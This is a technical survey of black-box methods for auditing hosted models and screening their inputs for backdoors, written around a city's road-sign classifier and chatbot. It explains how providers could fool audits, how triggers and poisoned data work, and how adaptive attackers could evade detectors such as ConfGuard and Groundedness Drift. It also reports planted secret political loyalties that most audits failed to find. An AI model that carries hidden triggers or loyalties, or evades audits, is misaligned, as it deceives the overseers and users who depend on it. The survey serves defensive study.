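Any comparison fails if the provider recognises the test queries and answers them with a clean model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) shows that a platform can easily fool a regulator who relies on a public dataset. A provider could fool the city's inspector in the same way by checking incoming photographs against a published collection of road signs. The photographs taken by city staff are safer because the provider has never seen them.

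Queries from MNTD and BProm are easy to recognise. MNTD's ten inputs don't resemble anything a customer would send, and BProm sends thousands of small pictures with similar borders. Neither paper tests a provider who looks for such queries. Mystery shopping looks like normal business as long as the authority's identity and task remain secret. Berta and colleagues suggest placing the order through subcontractors, but a suspicious provider can still deliver a clean model.

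The rank test uses ordinary prompts to avoid detection. The character test that Zhu and colleagues compared it with sent ten prompts ten times each, which a provider could notice. For the rank test, they took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and sent each one once. But WildChat is public, so a careful tester would write new prompts or collect private ones. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method against a provider who fully understands it. Such a provider could use the genuine model for prompts on which the substitute would give unusual ranks.

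A regulator may also be able to impose an audit protocol on the provider. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) assumes that it can, and proposes a protocol that limits how far the provider can manipulate its answers. Like the work on public datasets, the paper concerns audits in general, and nobody has yet shown that its approach exposes a backdoor.

### When agreement with a reference proves little

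A rank test that finds no difference suggests the service runs the published weights. But if someone put a backdoor into those weights before publication, the service and the reference both have it, so their answers agree. The same can happen with classifiers when a tester fine-tunes the "clean" reference models from a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor.

Poisoned data causes the same problem in mystery shopping. Suppose the city gives a training service its own photographs, including 300 that its photographer has poisoned. The provider trains its model honestly, and the city trains its reference models on the same photographs. All the models respond to the yellow sticker, so the distance between them is small. The comparison can expose a dishonest provider, but it can't reveal that someone poisoned the data all the models share.

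A test that uses ordinary prompts may also miss a real difference. Zhu and colleagues did not test backdoors with triggers, but their analysis shows how hard these would be to find. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the squared difference between the observed ranks and an even spread, averaged over the whole range. If only a share q of prompts contain the trigger, and the two models are otherwise identical, this average is multiplied by q². A test that needs 100 prompts when every answer differs would therefore need about 100 million if one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger. If no prompts contained it, the test would flag the service only as often as it flags an identical model.

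Planting a backdoor may also change a model's ordinary answers, as other fine-tuning does. The rank test could then detect the backdoor without the trigger, but it would also flag harmless fine-tuning. An attacker could also try to keep the ordinary answers close to those of a clean model, as the adaptive provider did with classifiers.

In theory, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has a clean copy of the original model. The abstract in Schneier on Security's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* describes how to plant a backdoor in any model using digital signatures. Without the attacker's secret key, no observer with realistic computing power can detect the backdoor.

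## Screening inputs while the service is in use

A city that suspects its road-sign service has a backdoor cannot always switch it off, because a replacement may take months or the evidence may be too weak to end the contract. In the meantime, the city can check every photograph for a trigger, which is called input-level detection. A person or a second classifier then handles the flagged photographs, and the city uses the service's answer for the rest.

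### Early screens for images

The first screening methods altered each incoming image and checked whether its label changed. They assumed that a trigger influences the label more than everything else in the image, so altering a triggered image would affect its label differently from altering an ordinary one.

STRIP (2019) blends each incoming image with a series of clean images. The prediction for an ordinary image changes from blend to blend, but a triggered image keeps getting the target label. STRIP measures how much the confidence scores vary and flags the image if they vary too little.

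SCALE-UP (2023) multiplies every pixel value by two, three and so on, which brightens the image until parts of it are pure white. Ordinary images tend to lose their predicted label as this happens, while images with a trigger tend to keep it. The score is the share of brightened copies that get the same label as the original image, so the method needs only the service's predicted labels, not its confidence scores.

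TeCo (2023) also needs only hard labels. It applies several kinds of corruption to the image, such as blur and noise, and records how strong each has to be before the label changes. These strengths are similar for an ordinary image. They differ more for a triggered image, because a trigger may survive one kind of corruption and fail under another.

The method in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* pastes the central part of the incoming image into clean images, and the central parts of clean images into the incoming one. If the model keeps predicting the incoming image's label for these combined images, the incoming image is suspicious. Cutting and pasting cannot isolate a trigger that covers the whole picture, so the method also adds random noise. Slight noise may break such a trigger while leaving the object recognisable, in which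 case the triggered image's label changes more easily than a clean image's, whereas SCALE-UP flags images whose labels are harder to change.

All of these methods use extra queries for every image. With 16 region sizes, 16 noise levels and 30 clean images, the pasting method needs 2 × 16 × 30 + 16 × 30 = 1,440 queries per photograph. On a network that takes 10,000 photographs a day, that is 14.4 million queries a day.

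### What a screen does to a clean model

*Prompting the Unseen* ran TeCo and SCALE-UP on backdoored models and on clean ones:

| Trigger | TeCo, backdoored model | TeCo, clean model | SCALE-UP, backdoored model | SCALE-UP, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.811 | 0.451 | 0.788 | 0.510 |
| Blended | 0.726 | 0.395 | 0.769 | 0.464 |
| WaNet | 0.935 | 0.441 | 0.777 | 0.425 |

The figures are AUROCs, and on clean models they are all close to chance or below it. Since the trigger does nothing on a clean model, the AUROC measures only whether the detector can tell stamped images from plain ones. A value of 0.5 means it cannot, which does no harm. A value of 0.395 means the detector tended to rate stamped images as less suspicious than plain ones.

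The F1 scores in the same experiment suggest how high the false positive rate (FPR) was. On the clean model with BadNets patches, TeCo's F1 was 0.526 and SCALE-UP's was 0.524. If half of the test images carried the patch, a detector that flagged images at random would have to flag about 55% of them to reach those scores. The thresholds may therefore have rejected around half of the ordinary images. A user can avoid this by setting the threshold using clean inputs sent to the service itself, but at an FPR of 5% the city would still have 500 false alarms a day.

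*Prompting the Unseen* concludes that users should test the model first and screen inputs only if the test finds a backdoor and the model has to stay in use. This makes sense when false alarms are a serious problem. However, model-level tests also miss backdoors, so a city could reasonably screen inputs even after a negative result if it considers a misread stop sign worse than having to check 500 photographs.

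### Residual attack success

A screen can let an attack through, and it can also flag an input on which the attack would have failed anyway. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, therefore count only the triggered inputs that both succeed and pass the screen:

residual ASR = triggered inputs that receive the target label and pass the screen / all triggered inputs

Suppose the city tests a screen on 800 stamped signs from classes other than "speed limit", and the backdoored service reads 784 of them as "speed limit". The attack success rate (ASR) before screening is 98%. The results below are invented:

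| Screen | Successful attacks flagged | Residual ASR | FPR | False alarms per 10,000 clean signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 784 | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| High threshold | 704 of 784 | 10% | 2% | 200 |
| Low threshold | 768 of 784 | 2% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Flag everything | 784 of 784 | 0% | 100% | 10,000 |

Choosing a screen requires both residual ASR and FPR, because flagging every input would minimize residual ASR but make the service unusable, and using no screen would minimize FPR. In the test, the low threshold stops 64 more attacks than the high one, but it would also add 1,800 false alarms a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people are available to check flagged photographs and how often attackers use the trigger.

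Comparing a screen with one that flags inputs at random also helps. A random screen with an FPR of 20% would also flag 20% of the attacks, leaving a residual ASR of 0.98 × 0.80, or about 78%. The low threshold leaves 2%, so the screen clearly responds to the trigger. The report should also include the ASR before screening, because a weak attack has a low ASR even without a screen.

Liu and Zou's comparison shows how a low false positive rate (FPR) can mislead. A detector called BBCaL flagged no clean inputs for any of the backdoors planted in one language model, but its residual attack success rate (ASR) was at least 98.7%. BBCaL flagged only scores above a cut-off, and many scores were tied at the cut-off, so it let nearly every attack through.

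### BDFirewall: cleaning the image instead of rejecting it

A flagged photograph still needs an answer from somewhere. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, describe a system that tries to remove the trigger so that the service can classify the image correctly. It changes the image before sending it and needs no extra queries to the service. It works in three stages, starting with the most visible kind of trigger:

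1. For patches, one network marks the parts of the image that look as if they belong together, and a second network repaints the rest. Li and colleagues train both on clean images with random triangles, squares and circles pasted onto them.
2. For patterns blended into the whole picture, a third network treats the ordinary picture as noise and tries to recover the pattern beneath it. The system then subtracts the recovered pattern from the image.
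3. For nearly invisible triggers, the system adds slight random noise to disrupt the trigger and removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network that restores images in many small steps. It uses 20 steps.

The order of the stages matters because noise blurs the edges that the first stage relies on. When Li and colleagues ran the third stage first, the attack success rate after cleaning rose from 2.4% to about 25% for BadNets patches.

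The evaluation covered 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of two other image datasets. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 results. The SIG attack adds a faint wave pattern to the picture.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Triggered images given their true label | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 2.4% | 84.7% | 91.3% | 87.1% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 4.0% | 74.7% | 93.5% | 88.5% |
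| SIG | 99.9% | 2.0% | 74.7% | 90.1% | 87.8% |
| WaNet | 89.7% | 2.8% | 84.4% | 91.2% | 85.6% |

ASR falls sharply for every attack, including WaNet, which several of the model-level searches miss. The results in the fourth column are less impressive. After cleaning, 4.0% of the images with the blended trigger still received the target label and 74.7% received the right one, so about 21% received some other wrong label. The attacker no longer controls the labels on those images, but a car that relied on them would still receive wrong labels.

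Cleaning flags no images, so it has no FPR. But it is applied to every image and lowers clean accuracy, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In the BadNets row the loss is 4.2 percentage points. On 10,000 signs a day, that would mean about 420 more misread signs, and nobody would know which ones. A screen with an FPR of 5% would flag about 500 signs but leave the answers for the others unchanged. Rejection may be safer if the city has staff to check flagged photographs, but cleaning is better if the city needs an immediate answer for every sign.

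The cleaning networks also need suitable training images. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Li and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10. Training them on CIFAR-100 instead lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points on average, but raised the ASR by only 1.1 points. A city would therefore do best to train the networks on its own street photographs.

BDFirewall failed on a semantic backdoor whose trigger was a green car, because nothing in such a picture looks out of place. Li and colleagues consider this a narrow class of attack, since the attacker needs a particular kind of object rather than a pattern that can be added to any image. BDFirewall was also less effective against stronger patterns. When a SIG trigger changed pixels by up to 40 of 255 brightness levels, only 59.1% of the triggered images received their true label.

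Classifying an image with the system takes about 30 times as long as without it. Li and colleagues cut the diffusion steps from 20 to five, which more than halved the cleaning time but reduced the share of blended-trigger images given their true label from 74.7% to 61.8%. They did not test the system against an adaptive attacker. Someone who knew the method could train the same three networks and keep trying triggers until one survived.

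### ConfGuard: unusually certain text

A backdoor can make a language model write a particular sentence. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such sentences in the output. Its main example is a command that downloads and runs a malicious program, which could be dangerous if the model controls a computer.

The method relies on repetition in the poisoned training data. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and trains for three rounds, the model trains on the target sentence 3,000 times, but on each clean example only three times. It learns the target sentence so thoroughly that, once the sentence begins, almost every token has a probability close to 1. In ordinary text, the probability of the most likely next word regularly drops because several words could follow.

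ConfGuard counts consecutive output tokens with a probability above 0.99, resetting the count to zero at any other token. If the count passes 10, the system flags the output and stops the model. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary answer has token probabilities of 0.999, 0.995, 0.62 and 0.998, so the count goes 1, 2, 0, 1. A memorised command would raise the count to 11 without a reset, and the system would flag it.

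The user needs no extra queries, only the probability of the most likely token at each position. Most endpoints in the OpenRouter survey would not supply that probability. The user also has to trust the reported values, because a dishonest provider could report slightly lower probabilities for its own target sentence and keep the count from ever reaching 11.

Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average detection rate, followed by the FPR, for outputs containing the malicious command. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice question sets, and UltraChat is a collection of conversations.

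| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

Detection rates are high throughout, but false alarms are not always rare. The highest FPR was 60.1%, on CommonsenseQA, for a Qwen model with a different target sentence. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included those questions or similar ones, which would make its confidence in its ordinary answers very high. Other memorised text, such as licence terms or famous quotations, might cause false alarms for the same reason. A user should measure the FPR on ordinary prompts from the intended application instead of relying on the published average.

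Requiring every token to pass worked better than applying an equivalent limit to the tokens' combined probability. When Wang and colleagues tested the combined limit for Llama on SIQA, the detection rate was about the same, but the false positive rate rose from 1.7% to 5.2%. ConfGuard also adds almost no delay. The average response took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 without it.

All the tests used fixed target sentences, and the models always output the most likely token. Backdoors without a fixed target sentence would probably escape detection. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments is hard to predict by design, so its tokens should have low probabilities. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted can appear in any wording. An attacker who knew about ConfGuard could also train the model on several versions of the target sentence, so that it has a choice of words every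 few tokens, or use a sentence of ten tokens or fewer. Wang and colleagues did not test such attackers.

### Groundedness Drift: checking the stated reason

Some companies use language models as classifiers, for instance to moderate comments or sort news stories. Unlike a road-sign service, such a model can give a reason for its label. Liu and Zou found that a backdoor often changes the label without producing a reason that fits the input. Their method, Groundedness Drift, flags an input when the model's reason has too little in common with the text.

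#### The steps

1. The user asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary of its reason.
2. A program outside the model scores how closely the summary matches the input. The first measure is the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input, leaving out common words such as "the" and generic ones used in explanations. The second compares the summary with each clause of the input, giving more weight to rarer words, and keeps the best match.
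3. The drift is 1 minus the higher of the two measures.
4. Before using the screen, the user runs 256 clean examples through steps 1 to 3 and groups them by the label the model gave. For an FPR of 5%, the threshold for each label is the drift that only 5% of its group exceed. If a label has fewer than four examples, the user takes the threshold from all 256.
5. A new input goes to review if its drift is above the threshold for its label.

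For example, a film review might read "The plot drags and the acting is wooden". A model without a backdoor might output "negative" with the summary "Wooden acting and a plot that drags". All four content words in the summary occur in the review, so the drift is 0. If the review also contained a trigger, a backdoored model might output "positive" with the summary "A charming and heartfelt story". None of the three content words in this summary occur in the review, so if the second measure is also 0, the drift is 1.

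The threshold depends on the model's label because the user doesn't know the true label. It also allows for the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model wrongly labels a clean negative review "positive", that review stays in the "positive" group, and its drift helps set that group's threshold.

Each check takes one query and doesn't require token probabilities. However, the service has to accept the user's own instructions and return text. A classifier that returns only labels or scores cannot give a reason, so the check would not work on the city's road-sign service.

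#### Results at a 5% false positive rate

Liu and Zou planted four kinds of backdoor in two language models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, for each of five tasks: question types, toxic comments, news topics and two sets of film reviews. The triggers were rare words or inserted sentences, and they poisoned 10% of the training examples. They trained three models for each of the 40 combinations and tested each model on 200 clean and 300 triggered inputs.

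With a target FPR of 5%, the residual ASR was below 10% in 39 of the 40 combinations and below 2% in most of them. The measured FPR never exceeded 3.7%. ONION, an older detector that looks for words whose removal makes a text more natural, did much worse. On one set of film reviews, with Qwen as the model and rare words as triggers, it left a residual ASR of 49.0%, compared with 0.1% for Groundedness Drift.

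The exception was a contextual sentence trigger in news stories, again with Qwen, where the AUROC was 0.749 and the residual ASR was 50.3%. The same attack on Mistral left a residual ASR of only 1.0%, so the weakness seems to depend on the explanations a particular model generates. Asking for five randomly varied reasons and averaging their drift helped in one Qwen model, where the residual ASR was 23.7%, but the FPR was 7.0%.

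Liu and Zou are inconsistent about how they set the thresholds for their main results. They write in the main text that their method's thresholds came from the 256 clean examples, but in an appendix that every detector's threshold came from the clean test inputs. The second procedure would make the residual ASRs slightly too low but would not affect the very high AUROCs, so most of the method's advantage should remain.

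They also report no results for unpoisoned models. A threshold set on the model's own answers to clean inputs should keep the false positive rate near 5% for these models too, but fine-tuning may affect how a model writes its reasons, so the user should check the rate on fresh clean inputs.

#### Attackers who also shape the explanation

In the main tests, the attackers trained the model only to give the wrong label. Liu and Zou then trained Qwen to give both the wrong label and a reason that appeared to fit the news story. Groundedness Drift had an AUROC between 0.365 and 0.565 on the four attacks. At an FPR of 10%, the residual ASR was between 69.3% and 92.4%. Nearly all the triggered inputs succeeded before screening, so flagging 10% of inputs at random would have left an ASR of about 90%, and the screen did no better than that against the worst of these attacks.

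For such attackers, Liu and Zou propose a second check, Unsupported Groundedness, for inputs that pass the first. The user asks the model to quote up to two passages that support its label. The model then classifies the quotations alone, the story without them, and parts of the story such as the headline. If the label depends on a trigger in one place, most of the other parts should get a different label. The check takes up to 12 queries per input and averaged about nine on clean stories.

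| Four attacks with shaped explanations | Groundedness Drift | With the second check |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.365–0.565 | 0.630–0.670 |
| Residual ASR at 10% FPR | 69.3–92.4% | 46.2–63.3% |
| Residual ASR at 20% FPR | 46.1–85.6% | 43.4–50.6% |

The second check helps, but even when a user reviews a fifth of all clean stories, more than 40% of the triggered ones still succeed. One reason is that the suspect model is checking its own answers. It may quote the trigger sentence as evidence, and that quotation alone can set off the backdoor again. Liu and Zou conclude that the method can help choose inputs for human review but cannot block attacks automatically. They suggest an independent model as the checker, which would cost more and would itself have to be free of the backdoor.

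## Auditing hosted text and image generators

A tester can search for a trigger aimed at each label in a road-sign classifier, but a text generator has no short list of outputs to work through. A backdoor in the city's hosted chatbot for residents, for example, might make it recommend one building firm, give out a malicious link or insult a particular councillor, in any of thousands of wordings. The tester has to decide in advance what would count as misbehaviour, and then needs a person or another model to judge every answer.

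There are also far more possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases and about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases. The trigger also need not be a phrase.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is either a set of short strings spread across a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model. A tester who sends only single messages would never complete the first kind of trigger. With the second kind, a model can pass every test and then start to misbehave after a customer fine-tunes it, so the customer should repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

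A writing style can also be a trigger. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 1% of the training instructions in a chosen emotional tone without changing the requested task, then paired them with the attacker's response. For a general instruction-following task, this came to 364 examples. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 98.25% on four language models with about 7 billion parameters each.

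Liu and colleagues found that none of the individual words they examined fully explained the result, so a search for a fixed phrase would probably fail. In the city's case, a resident could set off such a backdoor without knowing it existed, just by writing an angry complaint.

### Self-feeding

Groundedness Drift and ConfGuard work only once someone uses the trigger, but an audit before purchase has to elicit the backdoor behaviour on its own. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, propose doing this by sending a model's answer back to it as the next input. They expect the text to drift from the opening question towards the fine-tuning data. If that data contained triggers, the model may eventually write one and then respond to it.

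The test has four steps:

1. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke" or "How do I make coffee?".
2. A program checks the answer for signs of malicious behaviour.
3. If it finds none, the tester sends the answer as a new message, without the earlier conversation.
4. The tester repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to ten answers, then starts a new chain with another opening message.

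With 20 opening messages, this takes at most 200 queries.

Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 2,000 examples, 1,600 of them poisoned. Each poisoned example paired a malicious request, such as one for login credentials, with the name of an attack category as the response, so the program in step 2 only had to look for certain keywords. For comparison, they also sent each opening message ten times without feeding anything back.

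| Model | Backdoored: chains that triggered | Clean: chains that triggered | Backdoored: messages that triggered when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0, 3 billion parameters | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Qwen-3, 8 billion | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
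| Phi-4, 15 billion | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All models | 23 of 120 | 2 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

Self-feeding detected five of the six backdoored models, counting a model as detected if at least one chain triggered. Of the 120 chains run on backdoored models, 23 triggered, a recall of 19.17%. The method raised 25 alarms, 23 of them correct, for a precision of 92.0%. Repeating the same message worked only on Mistral with "I lost my credentials can you help", a message already close to a trigger.

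#### What the clean controls show

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, which used the word "surveillance" in harmless contexts. This version produced more alarms than the backdoored one. If one triggered chain is enough to flag a model, the test flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. Counted by model, precision is 83%, since five of the six flagged models were backdoored, and the false positive rate (FPR) is 17%. With so few models, the detection rate could be as low as 44% and the FPR as high as 56%.

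Hasan and Hossain argue that low recall matters little, because the tester runs many chains and needs only one to succeed. If each chain triggers with probability π, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of N chains triggers is:

1 − (1 − π)^N

With π at 19% and 20 chains, the detection rate is about 99%. The same formula applies to false alarms. Two false alarms in 120 clean chains is a rate of 1.7% per chain, or about 29% over 20 chains. Running more chains therefore raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate.

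Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, with 60% fewer queries. Hasan and Hossain recommend this limit, but they found it from the results for these same models. Under that limit, the detections of Granite, Llama and Phi-4 each depend on one chain out of 20. The shorter version would need testing on new models.

The clean controls were the original models, before any fine-tuning. A better control would be the same models fine-tuned on only the 400 harmless examples. The backdoored models gave shorter and more casual replies than the originals, which Hasan and Hossain suggest as a possible warning sign. But this difference could come just from fine-tuning on casual chat, which an honest developer might also do.

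#### Why the method may not carry over

In these experiments 80% of the training examples were poisoned, compared with the 1% to 3% that Hasan and Hossain consider realistic. A self-fed model receives its own output where a user's message would normally be, which seems to make it generate the kind of message that users wrote in the training data. Most of those messages were triggers. In a chain that began with "What is Python?", the Mistral model repeatedly generated questions about what help was needed, then a request for database credentials, and then the name of an attack in response to that request. If the method works this way, a model would be much less likely to generate a trigger at a realistic poisoning rate.

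The researchers ran all six models themselves, so the results do not come from live services. A customer could try the method on a hosted chatbot because it needs only text, but the provider's own instructions and content filters might change what the chains produce. The customer would also need a better check in step 2, since a real backdoor would not output the name of its attack. Hasan and Hossain add that self-feeding can't find composite backdoors, which need several trigger words in different parts of the prompt at once.

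### Starting from the suspected behaviour

A tester can also look for the planted output first. Hasan and Hossain describe two detectors that do this, BAIT and ICLScan.

BAIT, by Shen and colleagues (2025), tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a planted sentence, then follows the tokens to which the model assigns high probability across many ordinary prompts. The method relies on the same memorisation that ConfGuard detects. BAIT averaged an AUROC of 0.98 on 153 language models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. However, it needs token probabilities, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it.

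ICLScan, by Pang and colleagues (2025), needs only text. It uses in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Pang and colleagues found that a model with one backdoor learns a second one unusually easily. They think it extends an existing link between a signal and a response, whereas a clean model follows whatever most of the examples show. The test works as follows:

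1. The tester chooses the behaviour to look for and makes up a new trigger.
2. The tester writes a prompt containing worked examples. Most show correct answers, and a small share, α, show the new trigger followed by the chosen behaviour.
3. The tester adds a fresh input with the new trigger and records whether the model shows the behaviour.
4. After several such probes, the tester flags the model if its success rate exceeds a threshold set just below α.

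Suppose the city fears that its chatbot favours a certain building firm, and a tester gives it a prompt with ten examples. In two of them, the word "marzipan" leads to a recommendation of that firm, so α is 20%. With a threshold of 18%, the tester would flag the chatbot if it recommended the firm in at least four of 20 probes.

Pang and colleagues tested ICLScan on triggers made of words, phrases, sentences and combinations of these. Its precision, recall and AUROC were all close to 1.000 with 10 to 20 queries, while the best competing method had an average AUROC of 0.621. However, the tester must already know what type of behaviour the attacker planted, and Hasan and Hossain note that ICLScan cannot detect backdoors whose malicious output keeps changing. A tester could check for 100 suspected behaviours with about 2,000 queries, but each extra test would increase the chance of a false alarm,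 and the tests would still miss any behaviour the tester had not suspected.

### An audit for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger tested what auditors can find when a model's loyal behaviour towards a politician has no fixed wording. The three main models showed this behaviour about 70% of the time in new test conversations with users whose extreme views would benefit the politician.

#### Five manual techniques

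The auditors used five techniques:

- **Interrogation:** the auditor asks the model directly about its loyalty.
- **Answer prefilling:** the auditor writes the start of the model's answer.
- **Scratchpad prefilling:** the auditor writes the start of what looks like the model's private notes.
- **Base-model generation:** the auditor leaves out the usual chat format.
- **Model-completed user turns:** the auditor writes the first message, and the model then writes both sides of the conversation.

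For each technique and level of knowledge, Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts and sent each one three times, for 30 answers per model. The table shows the best result from any technique on any model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | Level 2, and the condition that activates the loyalty | 0 of 30 |
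| 4 | Level 2, and the name of the politician | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 5 | All of the above | 10 of 30 (33%) |

The zeros hold for every technique on all seven models, although any single result of 0 in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. Knowing the politician's name helped, but knowing only the activating condition did not. Lamerton and Roger do not count level 5 as a real audit, because the auditor is only confirming an answer it already has.

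Interrogation is the only one of the five methods that works through an ordinary chat window. At level 4, it succeeded in two to five of the 30 answers for each of the four models trained on the full-strength data. For three models trained on data with a smaller share of poisoned examples, it succeeded in at most one of 30 answers.

#### Invented confessions

A language model judged whether each answer revealed the loyalty, and people then checked the 106 answers it had flagged and confirmed 71. The judge's instructions included a warning that models questioned this way often make up hidden objectives that nobody trained into them.

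Lamerton and Roger could reject the invented confessions because they knew the real loyalty, which an auditor at level 1 or 2 would not know. If the city's chatbot said it served a foreign government, the city could not tell whether it had found a backdoor or had only prompted the model to invent a confession. The auditor can ask a model of known origin the same questions to see how often it makes similar claims.

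#### Automated audits with Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing tool by Fronsdal and colleagues in which an automated agent converses with the model under test. Lamerton and Roger gave the agent instructions to match each level of knowledge and ran 20 audits per model and level. Petri's judges then scored the conversations on four scales, including how concerning they were, and people read the transcripts for signs of the loyalty.

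The loyal behaviour never appeared in Petri's conversations at the first three levels. The judges' scores were similar for trained and untrained models at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, people found loyal behaviour in 8 of 20 audits of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 10 of 20 for the 7-billion model and 8 of 20 for the 32-billion model.

But the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the planted loyalty also looked loyal in 14 of 20 audits, more often than the version with it. Both had received prompts from a user with extreme views who supported the politician, and a small model may go along with such a user. An auditor who saw only those 14 transcripts could easily have reported a secret loyalty by mistake.

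Changing the name is a useful control because it doesn't need a second model. Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians. With the manual techniques, they got a positive result in 9 of 50 answers for the right politician and in 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the others. Petri's scores also separated the right politician from the others on three of the four scales. A customer could run this check through an interface, but at level 4 Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully between the names.

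An auditor without hints could try every combination of person and condition. With 100 possible people, 20 possible conditions and 20 audits per combination (invented figures), this would take 40,000 audits, each a full conversation. The auditor would have to shorten the list by considering who might want to plant such a loyalty.

The study covers one kind of loyalty in one family of models. The loyal behaviour appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, particularly for the models trained on diluted data. Some of the missed detections may therefore be due to how narrowly these models learned the behaviour, and a broader loyalty might be easier to find. Even so, the study is strong evidence that a chatbot with a harmful planted behaviour can pass this kind of audit.

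### Backdoors in image generators

Earlier black-box detectors for text-to-image generators compared the output pictures, on the assumption that pictures made from prompts with a trigger look more alike than ordinary ones. Newer backdoors can change only one part of the picture and leave the rest to vary. For example, a generator might put the same company's logo on every shirt while the people, places and lighting differ each time.

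*BlackMirror*, a CVPR 2026 paper by Li, Xu and colleagues, describes a two-part detector that compares each generated picture with its prompt. MirrorMatch identifies what the picture shows and flags content that does not fit the prompt. MirrorVerify then varies the prompt and checks whether the same mismatch recurs. For example, MirrorMatch would flag a logo that the prompt did not ask for. If the logo appeared again in pictures of a cyclist, a teacher and a crowd, MirrorVerify would treat it as a sign of a backdoor. A logo that appeared only once would more likely be an ordinary error.

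Li and colleagues report that the detector improves detection performance by more than 15% over earlier methods and reduces false positives by more than 30%. It needs no training and no access to the generator's internals, so a user could apply it to a hosted service. An operator would still have to measure the false positive rate on its own prompts, because a percentage reduction does not show how many false alarms remain.

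Stable mismatches can also occur in clean generators. If most pictures of offices in the training data include a computer, the generator may keep adding one without being asked. As with functional triggers in clean classifiers, the tester should run the same prompts on a clean generator for comparison. BlackMirror also can't reveal a mismatch caused by a trigger unless one of the prompts contains that trigger.

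### What access to the model adds

A tester who has the model's weights can search for triggers in ways that an interface does not allow. These methods give better results in some respects, but each makes its own assumptions.

#### Trying candidate words

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers include single words, longer phrases, names, a writing style and a particular person as the topic. The tester in their scenario has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

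Their most successful search, token look-up, does not use the weights. It inserts each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These figures measure how well the ranking works, but not how often a tester would find an unknown trigger. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position used in training. A customer could run the same search through an interface, but it would take 3.6 million queries. If the trigger were a two-token phrase, the customer would have to try billions of candidates.

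Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They found strings that made the model misbehave, but these were general jailbreaks that work without a backdoor. Token look-up had a similar problem. On one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the typical non-trigger candidate still had an attack success rate of 53%. On one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also produced the wrong label, so the ranking was not evidence that the method had identified the trigger.

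The weights help to separate planted triggers from these accidental ones. Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. They write this sensitivity as σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate c:

ratio = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

A planted trigger tends to bypass the part of the model that produces refusals, which lowers the ratio. Restricting candidates with an ASR of at least 30% to those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most accidental triggers and kept nearly all planted ones. A tester who can only send queries can't calculate this ratio. The paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its method description and 0.80 in its results, so a tester should choose the cut-off using separate models.

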